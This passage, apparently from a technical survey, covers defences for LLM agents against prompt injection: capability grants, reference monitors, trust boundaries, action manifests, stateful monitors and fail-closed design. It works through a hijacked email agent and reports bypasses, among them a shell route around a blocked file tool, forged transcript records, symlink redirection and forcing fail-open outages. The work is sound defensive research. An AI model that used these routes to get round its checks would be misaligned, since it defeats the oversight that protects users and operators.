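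The last two rows of the table, expiry and counts, are not in the DelegateGuard prototype. An expiry is easy to add, since a child's must be no later than its parent's. Counts need more care because, although two agents can safely hold the same list of destinations, the manager may get two emails if each agent holds an allowance of one. The software has to move the allowance from parent to child instead of copying it.

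Another weakness of separate lists is that they permit every combination of operation and file. Suppose an agent needs to add lines to a log and overwrite a spreadsheet. A single grant listing both operations and both files would also allow it to overwrite the log. Two narrower grants, each pairing one operation with one file, avoid the problem.

Tran-Truong and colleagues tested DelegateGuard on 45 attacks across five office workflows. One open model proposed the attacker's action in 42 cases and another did so in 44, and DelegateGuard blocked all of these proposals. In another test of 90 multi-turn runs, it reduced the leakage rate from 84% to 20%, and the agents still completed every task.

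DelegateGuard can't stop every leak, and Tran-Truong and colleagues prove that no monitor of this kind could. It checks the label on the data and the destination, but not the content or quantity of the data. A hijacked agent can therefore leak data through a destination that the task needs and outsiders can observe. In one of the researchers' workflows, an agent reviews code containing a security flaw that is still secret and posts a review comment. If outsiders can read the comments, a hijacked agent can publish the flaw in one. Preventing this requires inspecting the content to some extent, or a rule about when secret data may lose its label.

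### Checking a program before it runs

The systems described so far check actions one at a time as the agent works. Many agents write a short program that makes a series of calls, and a compiler can check the whole program before it runs. Odersky and colleagues built TACIT, which does this for programs in Scala 3, whose compiler can track which capabilities each piece of code uses.

In TACIT a capability is an ordinary value in the program, such as an object that represents one file. Code can't touch the file without it. The compiler records the capabilities that a function uses as part of the function's *type*, the description of what goes in and what comes out. A function that turns text into text and uses no capabilities has the type

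`String -> String`

If the function also writes to a file, `f`, its type is

`String ->{f} String`

TACIT uses this difference to protect secrets. It keeps secret data in a sealed container, and the agent can work on the contents only by passing in a function that uses no capabilities. The agent can count the clauses in a confidential contract, or have an isolated model summarise it, and the result stays in a container. If the function also writes the contract to a file or sends it over the network, the compiler rejects the program.

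The compiler can enforce an expiry in the same way. Adapted to the email example, a program might borrow permission to write to the manager for the length of one block of code:

```
withMail("manager@company.example"): mail =>
  mail.send(summary)
```

The `mail` permission lasts only until the block ends. A hijacked agent might try to keep it by having the block return a function that sends another message later. That function's type would have to include `mail`, which doesn't exist outside the block, so the program wouldn't compile.

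This kind of check covers every input the program could receive, not just those someone tested. It also adds no monitoring while the program runs. Odersky and colleagues found that agents could write code in this style with no significant loss in task performance. The agent doesn't have to be written in Scala, and existing agents can connect to TACIT as they would to any other tool.

The guarantee holds only if the compiler and TACIT's library are correct. TACIT bans several ordinary Scala features, such as unchecked type conversions, that would let code disguise a capability. The compiler cannot enforce some requirements. For example, the isolated model must keep no memory of earlier queries, which only the people running it can ensure.

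A program that compiles can still do harm with the permissions it has. If the developer gives the agent the capability to email anyone, a hijacked agent can write a valid program that emails the review desk.

### Who writes the scope?

Somebody has to decide that the capability covers only the manager. DelegateGuard leaves this decision to a trusted component that issues the initial grant, and Tran-Truong and colleagues state that the system can't repair a grant that is too broad. PORTICO depends on its contract in the same way. The decision can come from a rule written in advance, a model that reads the request, or the user.

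Rules written in advance work best for recurring jobs. In Silverlock's design, a person defines a template once for each kind of task. For example, a template might allow the nightly reconciliation to read three tables and post to one channel. When a task starts, software issues a grant limited to permissions that the template allows and that both the agent service and the person who requested the task hold. Each run reuses the template for its kind of task, so the number of templates grows only with the number of kinds of task.

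People who write such rules sometimes grant too much and sometimes too little. Silverlock observes that they may grant too much to avoid support requests. In Santos-Grueiro's tests, a fixed, narrow set of permissions blocked legitimate work that crossed into another part of the program. PORTICO recovered that work through rules for requesting more permissions, but the contract's author had to foresee the need.

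Giving the model a wide choice of requests is a poor substitute for foresight. In a four-episode diagnostic, Santos-Grueiro let the model formulate a broader range of requests without changing the rules for executing them. No forbidden action ran, but blocked proposals rose from 67 to 84.

Records of past runs can help correct a template. A permission that many successful runs never used may be unnecessary, and a refusal that repeatedly coincides with failed tasks may be a mistake. Silverlock proposes that a person still approve each change, because an attacker can repeat a forbidden action until it looks routine, and an unused permission may exist for a rare emergency. Changes apply only to later tasks, so an agent can't widen its own permissions by failing repeatedly.

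Templates suit the email agent less well, because its user may ask for almost anything. A model could instead write a grant to fit each request, but Mellafe Zuvic rejects this as circular, since the planted text that corrupts a call could also corrupt the scope. ScopeGate bars any part of the policy from coming from a model's output, directly or indirectly, even when a developer drafts the policy long before the agent runs.

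IntentCap answers much of this objection because trusted software sets the maximum scope and the model can only propose a narrower one. A deceived model could still choose the wrong recipient from two permitted ones, or propose a lease too narrow for the job, but it couldn't add the review desk. Some evidence suggests that the proposals are accurate. On 24 leases that the developers labelled by hand, IntentCap's grants matched the intended scope every time, while each alternative they tried granted too much in at least some cases.

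The hard part is then setting the maximum scope. IntentCap takes it from the structured parts of a request, such as files the user has selected and destinations she has named. But a request like "Email it to my manager" contains no address, so a person or a program has to supply one. If a model does this, it sets part of the scope. The risk is much smaller if the model chooses the address before reading any untrusted text, although it may still pick the wrong person or the management mailing list.

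The user could settle the matter herself, since she knows who her manager is. But approval prompts work badly as a routine control. Silverlock and Odersky et al. both warn that people who must approve every step stop reading the prompts. Anthropic found a 93% approval rate for its coding agent, which fits that warning but may also mean that most requests were reasonable.

Asking the user to confirm is more useful when the software issues the grant than before each call. DelegateGuard's design requires the user's confirmation, or a rule set by her organisation, before a grant can include a new external destination. The email agent could do the same by showing the user her manager's name and full address once, before it opens the page, so that the page can't influence the question. If the agent later asked to write to the review desk, it would need a new grant, which she would have to confirm.

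## Trust-boundary enforcement: where the check sits

A grant that names only the manager has no effect unless code checks each call against it and the agent can't reach the mail server any other way. That code belongs at a *trust boundary*, a point where requests or data pass between parts of a system that deserve different levels of trust. The email agent has one between the model, which the page may have manipulated, and the mail server, which delivers whatever it receives.

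### Anderson's three criteria

The standard test for such a check comes from a study that James Anderson wrote for the US Air Force in 1972. Anderson described a *reference monitor*, a mechanism that checks every use of a resource by a program, and set three criteria for it. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Ring-0 by Default*, apply them to coding agents:

- **Non-bypassable.** Every relevant access goes through the monitor. This is Saltzer and Schroeder's complete mediation.
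- **Tamper-proof.** The programs that the monitor governs can't modify it.
- **Verifiable.** The monitor is small and simple enough for people to show that it is correct.

Li and colleagues grade prompt rules, tool-call hooks and sandboxes against these criteria. The table extends the comparison to a judging model and a network proxy, and adds a column for the running example.

| Where the check sits | Can an action avoid it? | Can the agent alter it? | Can people verify it? | Can it separate the two emails? |
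| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rule in the system prompt | Yes, if the model ignores it | Yes, text on the page can override it | No | Only if the model does |
| Second model as judge | No, if software sends it every call | It can write part of the judge's input | No | Usually |
| Wrapper around a tool | Yes, through any tool without one | No, if its code and settings are out of reach | Often | Yes |
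| Network proxy | No, if every other route out is closed, but it misses local changes | No, if it runs outside the agent's account | Often | Only if it can read the request's contents |
| Operating-system sandbox | No, for the processes inside it | No, unless the system itself has a flaw | Yes, according to Li and colleagues | No, both emails use the same connection |

A model used as a judge is outside the agent, but it still reads text that the agent controls. Li and colleagues examined the built-in reviewers in Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI. Both receive the text of the proposed action. Codex CLI's reviewer also receives the agent's justification, and its verdict goes into a file that the agent can write to. These are design weaknesses; the researchers did not try to trick either reviewer into approving something harmful.

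Wrappers often fail the first criterion. In Google's Gemini CLI, the file tool blocked writes outside the project folder even in the most permissive mode, but the shell tool had no such check. Li and colleagues gave the agent a task involving such a write five times. With no attacker involved, the model wrote the file through the shell every time, in four of the runs after the file tool had blocked the write. In the same mode, Gemini CLI, Claude Code and Codex CLI could all edit their own settings files, which bears on the second criterion, but Li and colleagues did not test whether the changes took effect.

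A sandbox closes such routes because the operating system applies it to every process inside. But its rules cover files and connections, so they can't limit mail to a particular recipient, such as a manager. A developer therefore needs a wrapper that checks the recipient and a sandbox that makes the wrapper the only way to send mail.

### Five boundaries and what crosses them

An agent has other boundaries besides the one in front of its tools. *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (Jing, Hu and colleagues, 2026) sorts the research literature by five boundaries. It gives each one a contract that limits the trust, authority, capability and state that may pass through. Crossing a boundary is a violation only when something exceeds the contract.

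| Boundary | What crosses it | Example of a violation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| User–agent | Requests, pasted text, images | Pasted text overrides the company's rule on outside email |
| Agent–tool | Tool descriptions, arguments, results | A mail tool's description tells the model to copy in a third party |
| Agent–execution | Commands, code, clicks | The model's call reaches the mail server unchecked |
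| Agent–agent | Messages, delegated jobs, shared memory | A mailing agent treats another agent's message as the user's order |
| System–environment | Web pages, documents, incoming email | The hidden line becomes an instruction |

Jing and colleagues assign each failure to the earliest boundary it violates and treat later violations as propagation. The hijacked email therefore begins at the system–environment boundary. This helps a developer find the cause, but the best place for a check may be at a later boundary. A check at the system–environment boundary would have to recognise a malicious sentence among many harmless ones, whereas a check at the agent–execution boundary only has to compare an address with a grant. That comparison also covers a malicious tool description or a message from a hijacked agent, since each has to cause a tool call before it can send an email.

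The boundaries can be hard to tell apart in practice. The survey puts malicious output from an outside service at the agent–tool boundary and a poisoned web page at the system–environment boundary, but the email agent receives both as tool results.

Resuming a saved session crosses a trust boundary that is easy to overlook. Li and colleagues added a forged record to the saved transcripts of the three coding agents and then resumed the sessions. Each agent loaded the record as a user message in all eight of its runs. The attack requires write access to the user's files, but coding agents often have that access, so a hijacked agent could insert forged instructions for the next session.

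In all 45 runs, sub-agents could write outside the project folder exactly when their parents could. In Codex CLI, a sub-agent could put a false sender line in its report, and the parent received nothing that distinguished it from a real one. The test covered only the sender line, not whether the parent obeyed the message.

### Names that come to point elsewhere

A correctly placed check can still approve access to the wrong file if it examines only the file's name. For example, a policy may allow a coding agent to read `notes.txt`. If `notes.txt` is a symbolic link (a small file that redirects to another) and its target holds passwords, the operating system will follow the link and open the password file.

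*Names Are Not Objects* (Commey, 2026) traces many recent attacks on coding agents to this gap. In one attack, six coding assistants followed a link and wrote to a file in the user's home folder, while their approval prompts showed only the link's name. Commands have the same problem, because an option can make a harmless-looking program write files or start other programs. Folders also have it when another tool will later treat their contents as code to run.

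Commey's remedy is to authorise the object and then use only that object. The system, ZTAC, confines the agent so that it can reach files, programs and the network only through a *broker*. The broker handles a request to read a file as follows:

1. It follows any links to the real file and notes the identity number that the file system gives that file.
2. It applies the policy to the real file, whatever name the agent used.
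3. If the policy requires approval, it shows the reviewer the real file's name.
4. It opens the file one folder at a time, refusing any link on the way, and stops if the identity number has changed.

An approval covers one request for one object, works once, and expires after ten minutes. Commey tested the system and several simpler ones on 74 scripted attacks, assuming the attacker already controlled the agent.

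| Defence | Attacks that succeeded |
| --- | --- |
| None | 74 |
| List of allowed tools and commands | 66 |
| The same list, with a sandbox around each command | 56 |
| Broker, with the agent itself unconfined | 12 |
| Full system | 2 |

The difference between the last two rows shows the effect of non-bypassability. Ten attacks bypassed the broker, and all ten succeeded until Commey confined the agent's process. The two attacks that beat the full system hid a secret in traffic to a permitted destination. The system also held 14 attacks for human review, so their outcome would depend on the reviewer.

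The agent could still do 43 of 46 single operations, with eight approval prompts, but it completed only four of seven longer workflows. The broker's own median delay was 4 milliseconds for a request that did nothing.

Commey also reports eight flaws found in the system during development. Seven were gaps between a name and the object it referred to. In one, the reviewer approved reading a test certificate through a link, and the agent redirected the link to a password file before using the approval. Commey has fixed all eight, but the seven show how easily a developer can make this mistake even while looking for it.

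Email has the same gap. Suppose the user approves a message to `team@company.example`, a mailing list whose members the mail server looks up at delivery. If someone adds an outsider to the list after the approval but before delivery, the message also goes to a person the user never considered. The agent's software can't control who will be on the list later, but it could show the user the current members and send the message to them individually.

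### One manifest for the whole action

Santos-Grueiro's CXI applies a similar idea to whole actions. Its typed releases let a validated value fill one field, but an action can go wrong even if every field holds a permitted value. The contents of an edit may do something nobody authorised, or the agent may repeat a permitted action ten times. CXI therefore requires authority for the fields, the exact effect and the *invocation* (the act of making the call), and ties all three to a single record called an *action manifest*.

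Take the agent that is repairing a failed build and now wants to edit `src/login/session.py`. CXI admits the edit in six steps:

1. **Build the manifest.** Trusted code converts the proposed call to a standard form. It records details such as the account the call will run under, the current version of the project and the version of the policy.
2. **Check the fields.** Every field that selects or directs the edit needs a trusted source or a typed release for that field.
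3. **Check the exact effect.** Trusted code works out which files would change in this version of the project, with their old and new contents. A validator must have authorised precisely that change.
4. **Authorise the invocation.** A separate permission must cover making this call now, including any limit on retries.
5. **Spend the permission.** A ledger marks the permission as used for this manifest and returns a *lease*, which is good for one execution.
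6. **Execute.** The tool behind the gate makes the edit, and it accepts only calls that carry the lease.

If *m* is the manifest, the guarantee is

Admit(*m*) ⇒ Fields(*m*) ∧ Effects(*m*) ∧ Invoke(*m*)

All three conditions refer to the same *m*, so an agent can't combine the file path from one approved action with the contents from another. CXI identifies the manifest by a *digest*, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the manifest changes. The same patch can affect different versions of the project differently. If the project changes after the validator's approval, the digest no longer matches and the gate refuses the edit.

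The invocation check catches attacks that argument provenance misses. For example, a page could tell the email agent to send the manager the same summary every five minutes. The recipient and body would be correct each time, but the permission would already be used up. In a set of 20 attack cases, a simplified check based on argument roles rejected 12, a version with per-field permissions but no ledger rejected 10, and the full design rejected all 20.

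Santos-Grueiro ran 400 episodes in which a coding agent worked on a software repository under CXI:

| Outcome | Episodes | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Task completed safely | 231 | 58% |
| Model's output was not a readable action | 73 | 18% |
| Readable action, but no authorisation for its effect | 61 | 15% |
| Authorised and executed, but the task failed | 35 | 9% |

No unauthorised field, effect or invocation reached execution. That is a good result for the gate, but it does not mean that no harm occurred, because a damaging patch would have counted as authorised if a validator had approved it. The 35 failures after execution show that an admitted action can still be a bad one. The 73 unreadable outputs reflect the model's difficulty with the format more than any judgement about security, and the 61 refusals may include good patches that an overly strict validator rejected.

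Writing the policies also takes care. The 24 tools in Santos-Grueiro's audit had 149 fields in total, and the first review of their policies found 18 problems, nine of them serious. These included overly broad fields for quoted text and payloads that could cause changes but weren't marked that way. A developer who knew the system less well than its designer would probably make more mistakes.

### One policy at four checkpoints

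CXI's guarantee covers only actions that pass through its gate. A company with several kinds of agent will need checkpoints in several places, and its security staff will expect one policy to have the same effect at each. *One Policy, Four Interception Points* (Shaw, 2026) tests whether this holds for Oathpost, a system Shaw designed and built. Oathpost's four checkpoints all consult one *policy decision point*, the service that decides whether a proposed call may go ahead.

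| Checkpoint | What it can pass on | Cases it could not carry, of 1,540 | Median delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wrapper inside the agent's program | All arguments | None (the baseline) | 39.5 ms |
| Hook that a coding agent runs before each call | Tool name and input, as the agent reports them | 1,188 | 43.9 ms |
| Network proxy | Destination and the main fields of the request | 367 | 54.7 ms |
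| Gateway in front of a tool server | Tool name and arguments | 1,195 | 91.8 ms |

The delays, measured on one laptop, include the time to make and record the decision. They are short compared with the seconds a model often takes to choose its next step.

When a checkpoint could handle a case, it almost always agreed with the baseline. In each full run, the decision, reasons and audit record matched in all 1,865 comparisons. This is not very surprising, because all four checkpoints query the same service. The main risk is that a checkpoint sends the wrong query or none at all.

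Shaw found one case in which the hook never consulted the decision point, because a preliminary check in the hook failed on a class of unusual argument values. Depending on the session's fail mode, the system either refused the call without recording a decision or left it to the coding agent's own permission rules. The policy and the decision point were correct. Shaw's handwritten tests missed the defect, but a set of 1,360 automatically generated tests exposed it.

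The gaps in coverage are a bigger concern than the defect. The hook could not carry 77% of the cases, so agreement on the rest is no evidence about most of the policy. Shaw attributes 857 of the hook's gaps and 878 of the gateway's to how the tests drove them, and better tests could fix those. Other gaps are limits of the product. If a policy lists the permitted network destinations but the gateway has no destination to report, the decision point treats the rule as not applicable and allows the call. An administrator could see that rule in the policy file and still have no control over destinations.

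Comparing decisions alone can also miss a fault. When Shaw deliberately made the checkpoints drop a call's arguments, the decision stayed the same in 97 of 217 cases because the policy did not depend on the missing arguments. Only a comparison with the original request revealed the loss. A later policy change could have made the decision wrong in any of those cases.

Oathpost also shows how hard Anderson's third criterion is to meet. Its decision point runs two separately written policy engines and gives no decision if they disagree about which rules a call breaks. Shaw introduced small changes into the engines' code, one at a time. Of the 343 altered versions that loaded, 66% made the engines disagree on at least one case, but 25% passed every test. Some of the changes that passed were harmless, but the study did not establish how many. Shaw wrote the system, the tests and the faults, so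 the results might differ with faults written by someone else.

### Effects inside a permitted program

When an agent calls `python report.py`, the script may read private files, rewrite others and contact a server, but none of this appears in the tool call. A checkpoint can't determine from the command's text whether running it is safe, because the same command may be safe at one moment and harmful the next.

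*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three commands. The agent uploads a harmless status report to an outside site, copies a confidential inventory over the report, then uploads the report again. The first and third commands are identical, but only the first should be allowed.

Tether decides by observing what each command does:

1. It runs the command on a disposable copy of the file system. It records the program's requests to the operating system and holds any outgoing network requests.
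2. It translates the record into simple actions such as read, copy and upload.
3. It checks each action against the policy, using labels that persist from earlier commands.
4. If the policy permits every action, Tether makes the file changes permanent and releases the network requests. Otherwise it discards them.

The persistent labels make the policy *stateful*, meaning that its answer can depend on what happened before. Tether's state has three parts:

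*S* = ⟨*T*, *P*, σ⟩

*T* is the label on everything the agent has read, *P* is the agent's privilege level, and σ gives the label on each file or network address. When the agent copies the inventory over the report, Tether updates σ to give the report the inventory's "sensitive" label, and the policy then blocks the second upload. *T* stays the same because the model did not read the inventory, so the agent can still upload other public files. The basic tracking loop would not allow those uploads if the inventory had entered the conversation.

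Sistla and colleagues replayed recorded runs from two benchmarks of coding and system administration tasks. They compared Tether with Claude Code's auto mode, in which a model (here Claude Sonnet 5) reviews each action.

| Monitor | Attacks caught, of 344 | Harmless runs blocked, of 1,590 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tether | 100% | 4.7% |
| Auto mode, default rules | 91.6% | 9.7% |
| Auto mode, given Tether's policy in writing | 89.2% | 3.5% |

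The comparison favours Tether because it includes only runs whose actions Tether can trace and model, and because Sistla and colleagues refined the policy by testing it on benchmark runs. The comparison still shows a weakness in the judging model, which could not detect attacks hidden inside scripts because it was given only the command.

Tether's false alarms come partly from conservative tracking. If a program reads one file and then writes another, Tether treats the second as if it may contain data from the first. A search through every folder can open a secret file, and Tether then blocks later actions as if the agent had read it. Even a false-alarm rate of 4.7% is a problem when attacks are rare. If one run in a thousand is an attack, Tether would block about 47 harmless runs for each attack it caught.

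Sistla and colleagues used the proof checker Lean to prove seven properties of the policy, including that secret data never enters the agent's conversation if none is there at the start. The proofs cover action sequences of any length, but they assume that Tether correctly translates a program's behaviour into actions. An attacking model got round an early version of Tether in 40% of attempts, partly because Tether did not handle files with more than one name. After two rounds of repairs, the rate fell to zero on a set of ten tasks.

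### Harm within permitted content

Tether would not distinguish the two emails in the running example if both went through the same mail service, because it would record both as uploads of public data to a permitted address. A check on the `to` field does distinguish them. Neither check catches the misleading summary described earlier, which goes to the manager but leaves out the criticism.

Coding agents can do the same kind of harm. An agent with permission to edit a file can put a subtle flaw in it, and no boundary check can tell that edit from any other. Sistla and colleagues estimate that 28.2% of the runs on one benchmark and 22.1% on the other need a judgement about content that no formal monitor can make. They suggest pairing Tether with a model that classifies the content, which would make the guarantee depend on the classifier. To check the summary, that model would have to compare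 the email with the page, so it too would read the attacker's text.

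## Fail-closed denial and best-effort behaviour

Any check on an agent can crash, time out or return an unreadable answer, including a model that compares the email with the page. The developer has to decide beforehand what happens to the email if a check fails. A *fail-closed* system refuses the call, and a *fail-open* system lets it run. *Best-effort* is the broader practice of applying a safeguard when it works and continuing without it when it doesn't.

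Developers often write best-effort code without meaning to. In *When Code Becomes an LLM Call*, Weng, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 496 places where 40 popular open-source agents call a language model and act on its reply. At 82% of these places, the program checked something both before and after the call, but only 5.3% met every requirement the researchers thought necessary for the task. For instance, Google's Gemini CLI has an optional policy checker that returns "allow" when the model's reply is empty, unreadable or missing, so later checks that would refuse on an error are never triggered.

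### Three reasons to refuse

People use "fail-closed" loosely for three situations that need different repairs:

- **Default deny.** The check works, and no rule permits the call. For example, the grant names only the manager, and the agent wants to write to the review desk.
- **Fail-closed.** The check doesn't finish. The agent wants to write to the manager, but the policy service times out.
- **Denial on doubt.** The check finishes but lacks a fact it needs. The address in `to` may have no label, or the agent may want to use a tool whose effects nobody has described.

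| Situation | Strict system | Best-effort system |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No rule permits the review desk | Refuses | Sends the email, because no rule forbids it |
| The policy service times out | Refuses, even though the manager is a permitted recipient | Sends the email and perhaps logs a warning |
| The address has no label | Refuses, or asks the user | Treats the address as the user's own |

A system can be strict in one case and lax in another. Suppose the policy permits email only to the manager, but the agent's software treats a time-out as permission. The policy service will refuse the hijacked email whenever it is running, but the email will go out during a two-minute outage. The missing label will also go unnoticed, because nothing checks the address during the outage.

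Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LEANGUARD*, describe a checkpoint that handles all three situations strictly. Its policies contain permits, requirements and prohibitions, and a call may run only under this condition:

allow ⇔ (at least one permit holds) ∧ (every requirement holds) ∧ (no prohibition holds) ∧ (no rule ended in an error)

The first part is default deny, and the last is fail-closed. Failing closed matters because a careless program may treat an error as "false". Suppose a rule forbids email to any address on a list of known attackers, and the list fails to load. If the program records that the address is not on the list, the prohibition doesn't apply and the email goes out. LEANGUARD records an error instead, and an error can't become a permission. Sankar and colleagues wrote the policies in Lean and proved that the checkpoint's verdict matches the formal meaning of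 the policy for every possible history of calls. The proof doesn't show that the policy is sensible or that the checkpoint has accurate information.

LEANGUARD also refuses to run tools whose effects it can't model. On DTap, a benchmark of attacks on agents in settings such as finance, travel and telecoms, it stopped 24,461 calls during attacks in six of the settings. Of those calls, 13% used tools it couldn't model, mainly general shell commands. Some of those commands were probably harmless. Instead of refusing them all, a system can observe each command's effects first, as Tether does.

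On DTap, the strictness cut the success rate of direct prompt injections from 57.9% to 5.9%, but it also cut the share of legitimate tasks completed from 53.1% to 12.5%. Most of this loss came from default deny, because the agents had permission to read records but not to change them. In the telecom setting, where legitimate tasks rarely change anything, completion stayed at about 75% and the success rate of direct attacks still fell from 55.1% to 2.4%. Granting the necessary write permissions would recover many of the lost tasks but would also give attackers more actions to exploit.

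Failing closed on errors can be much less disruptive. *PolicyGuard* (Park, Kim and Shim, 2026) describes a filter that uses a language model to stop people from pasting passwords and confidential data into a coding agent. It blocks the prompt if the model takes longer than ten seconds, the connection fails, or the answer is unreadable or contains an unknown verdict. In a test of 927 prompts, half the answers arrived within 0.67 seconds and 95% within 2.4 seconds, so the ten-second limit should rarely block anyone. The filter wrongly blocked 3.0% of harmless prompts.

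That figure may understate how much the stated rule would block. About 10% of the model's answers weren't in the required format, and Park and colleagues used a second, more permissive parser to extract verdicts from them. Applying "block anything unreadable" strictly would have blocked all 93 of those prompts. The permissive parser is a reasonable choice, but it adds a small amount of best-effort behaviour to a fail-closed design and needs the same scrutiny as the rest.

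### Refusing before the action

A refusal protects the outside world only if it comes before the tool runs. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) distinguishes *pre-action denial*, which stops a tool from running, from *post-action denial*, which lets the tool run and withholds its result. With post-action denial, the review desk still receives the email, but the agent does not receive the confirmation.

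Withholding a result can still be useful after the action has run. If the agent fetches a page and the software discards the text, any hidden instructions in it never reach the model. However, the page's owner has already seen the request, including any data in the URL. Some connections between agents and tools allow denial only after the action, so a developer who reads "enforcement enabled" in a product's settings should check whether the product blocks actions or only withholds their results.

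### "Not evaluated" as a third result

When a check breaks, the agent's software must still handle the call, even though the check hasn't established whether the call is acceptable. Bhardwaj and colleagues therefore require a third result, *unevaluated*, besides "complied" and "violated". A fail-closed system refuses an unevaluated call and a fail-open system runs it, but neither should record the call as "complied" or "violated".

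Suppose an agent makes 1,000 calls. The check passes 800, finds violations in 100 and breaks on the other 100.

| Treatment of the 100 unevaluated calls | Reported compliance |
| --- | --- |
| Count them as compliant | 900 of 1,000, or 90% |
| Count them as violations | 800 of 1,000, or 80% |
| Leave them out | 800 of 900, or 89% |

Bhardwaj and colleagues exclude the unevaluated calls, which gives the least misleading of the three rates. But the 89% applies to the whole set only if the check breaks at random. If it tends to break on strange inputs, the unevaluated calls may be the worst ones, so a report should also give their number.

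### A record for every decision

An operator investigating an outage needs to know which calls the policy service approved before it went down. Shaw (2026), in *No Decision Without a Record*, tested whether such a log stays complete during failures. The system was Oathpost, whose four checkpoints Shaw had compared in the study described earlier. Its policy service handles each call as follows:

1. It evaluates the call against the policy.
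2. It writes the decision to a database and waits until the database has stored it on disk.
3. It sends the decision to the agent's software.
4. If any earlier step fails, it sends an error instead of a decision.

After an error or a time-out, the agent's software follows the *fail mode* for that agent's role. Under `closed`, it refuses the call. Under `open_with_alert`, it runs the call and records locally that it ran without a decision.

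Each log entry contains a fingerprint of the entry before it, so anyone who alters an old entry breaks the chain. Losing the newest entries does not break the chain, so Shaw had the test program keep its own list of every answer it received and compared this list with the log afterwards.

Shaw tested 13 kinds of fault and a no-fault control, five times each, for 70 runs. The faults included killing the database, freezing it, cutting the network, filling the disk and killing the policy service itself. Each run lasted 75 seconds at 30 requests a second, and the fault usually lasted 20 seconds in the middle. Out of 155,946 requests, 125,112 received a decision, 29,166 received an error and 1,668 received no answer. The log contained every decision the service returned, and no request had two entries.

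A control experiment showed that the comparison could detect losses. Shaw set the database to confirm each entry before storing it on disk, then killed the database. Seven decisions disappeared over five runs, at least one in each, and every shortened chain still passed verification.

The log also contained 4,548 decisions (3.6% of the total) that arrived after the two-second timeout in Oathpost's software. A fail-closed agent would already have refused those calls, so the log would show "allow" for an email that was never sent. An auditor can therefore use the log as a list of decisions but not as a list of actions taken.

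In a further test, Shaw ran real tool calls through Oathpost's software while killing one component at a time. The table shows the cost of each fail mode:

| Component killed | `closed`: calls refused | `open_with_alert`: calls that ran before any decision arrived |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Database | 199 of 2,183 | 62 of 1,888 |
| Policy service | 60 of 1,857 | 41 of 1,770 |
| Store of running counters | 105 of 2,123 | 65 of 1,989 |

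Every `closed` call that ran had a recorded approval. In the last row, the policy service eventually decided on the 65 calls, so the records list them as both governed and ungoverned. Without its counters, the service couldn't apply rules such as a limit on emails per hour, so it recorded those rules as "not evaluated" instead of passed.

Each customer's entries must join the chain one at a time, so the wait for the disk limits how fast the service can work. Over five repetitions, one customer could get a median of 58.5 decisions a second (range 19.4 to 63.9), with 99% of answers arriving within half a second. A company running a few office agents would hardly notice this limit, but one running thousands might reach it. A slow database is a greater danger. When Shaw added a 50-millisecond delay in each direction, the service delivered about one decision a second.

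Shaw's guarantee for agents that enforce a policy depends on the `closed` setting, but Oathpost ships with `open_with_alert` as the default. The documentation recommends `closed` for these agents, but a customer who keeps the default gets a system that fails open, though it keeps good records. The evidence is also limited because the tests ran on one laptop with accidental faults and no attacker, Shaw wrote both the system and the tests, and the fault runs included no call that an enforcing agent's policy would have denied.

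### A year of fail-open

To see what the default could mean, suppose a company's agents make 10,000 consequential calls a day and its policy service is available 99.9% of the time. These numbers are illustrative. If *N* is the number of calls a year and *A* is the availability, the number that run without a check under fail-open is

*N* × (1 − *A*) = 3,650,000 × 0.001 = 3,650

If one call in 10,000 is harmful, the company should expect about 0.37 harmful unchecked calls a year, or about one every three years. Some managers would accept that risk to avoid interruptions.

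The calculation assumes that harmful calls and outages are unrelated, but an attacker who can cause an outage can make the harmful call during it. The chance that the check is down when a harmful call is made then rises from 0.1% to nearly 100%. The attacker needs only one call, and even a ten-minute outage is long enough for about 70 at the company's ordinary rate.

An attacker can cause such an outage in several ways. A hijacked agent can flood the service with harmless requests. Each Oathpost worker accepts at most 64 requests at once and returns an error for any beyond that, which affects the agent's software the same way a crash would. A very long document might make a classifier exceed its time limit. Unusual values can break the code that prepares a call for checking, as Shaw found with one of Oathpost's checkpoints. When the system fails closed, these tricks stop the agent from working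 but don't get the hijacked email sent.

### Lost availability

Stopping work also does harm. With the same numbers, a fail-closed system refuses 3,650 calls a year, nearly all of them legitimate. An attacker who wants only to disrupt the company would prefer a system that fails closed.

A developer can reduce the disruption by choosing a fail mode for each action according to what that action can do. If the policy service is down, the email agent could still save drafts but not send them.

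The checkpoint can also depend less on the network. *AuthGuard-R* (Chepuri and Srivastava, 2026) proposes a gate for robots that take their plans from language models. The operator signs a *mission*, which lists the permitted actions, objects, places and times. The gate can verify the signature once and keep the mission in protected memory, so later checks are quick and local. An email grant could work the same way. However, a local copy may miss a cancellation, so it needs a short expiry.

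### When stopping is dangerous

For a robot, refusing every action may cause the harm the gate is meant to prevent. A robot arm pressing on someone's hand must release it even if the authorisation service has crashed.

AuthGuard-R fails closed for ordinary actions such as deliveries, including when the gate's own software raises an error. Chepuri and Srivastava suggest a separate, small set of emergency actions that somebody authorises in advance:

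- stop moving;
- release dangerous force;
- return to a marked safe position;
- ask a human for help.

Each action has narrow conditions attached. After a crash, the robot must never fall back on running whatever the language model proposed, because that would remove every restriction at once.

A short list of emergency actions helps because people can review each one in advance. But an attacker can fake an emergency. A printed sign that says "Fire: return to base" could keep a delivery robot from delivering anything. The conditions that trigger these actions should therefore depend on trusted sensors, not on text the robot reads or the model's description of the situation.

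One of Chepuri and Srivastava's tests shows how easily a designer can omit such a condition. The gate approved a robot's return to base because the policy permitted it, although the designers had meant to permit it only when the battery was low. After they added the missing condition and replayed the action, the gate refused it. In 240 attack trials with two models, the planners followed an unauthorised change of mission 109 times, and the gate rejected all 109. The researchers call these results preliminary and haven't yet run the larger tests they plan in a robot simulator.

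Software agents sometimes need emergency actions too. An agent that manages servers might have standing permission to pause a deployment or call the engineer on duty. The email agent doesn't need any emergency actions, because nobody is harmed if a summary isn't sent.

### Half-finished plans

A refusal can come halfway through a task. Suppose a user asks her agent to move a meeting. The agent cancels the old booking, but then the policy service goes down, so the checkpoint refuses the new one. Each decision was correct, but the user now has no meeting room.

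Putting the steps in a safer order is part of the remedy. The agent can book the new room before it cancels the old one, so an interruption leaves her with two rooms instead of none. Checking the whole plan before the first step, as *SPA* does, finds forbidden steps early, but the service can still fail later. Where possible, the software should also be able to undo each step.

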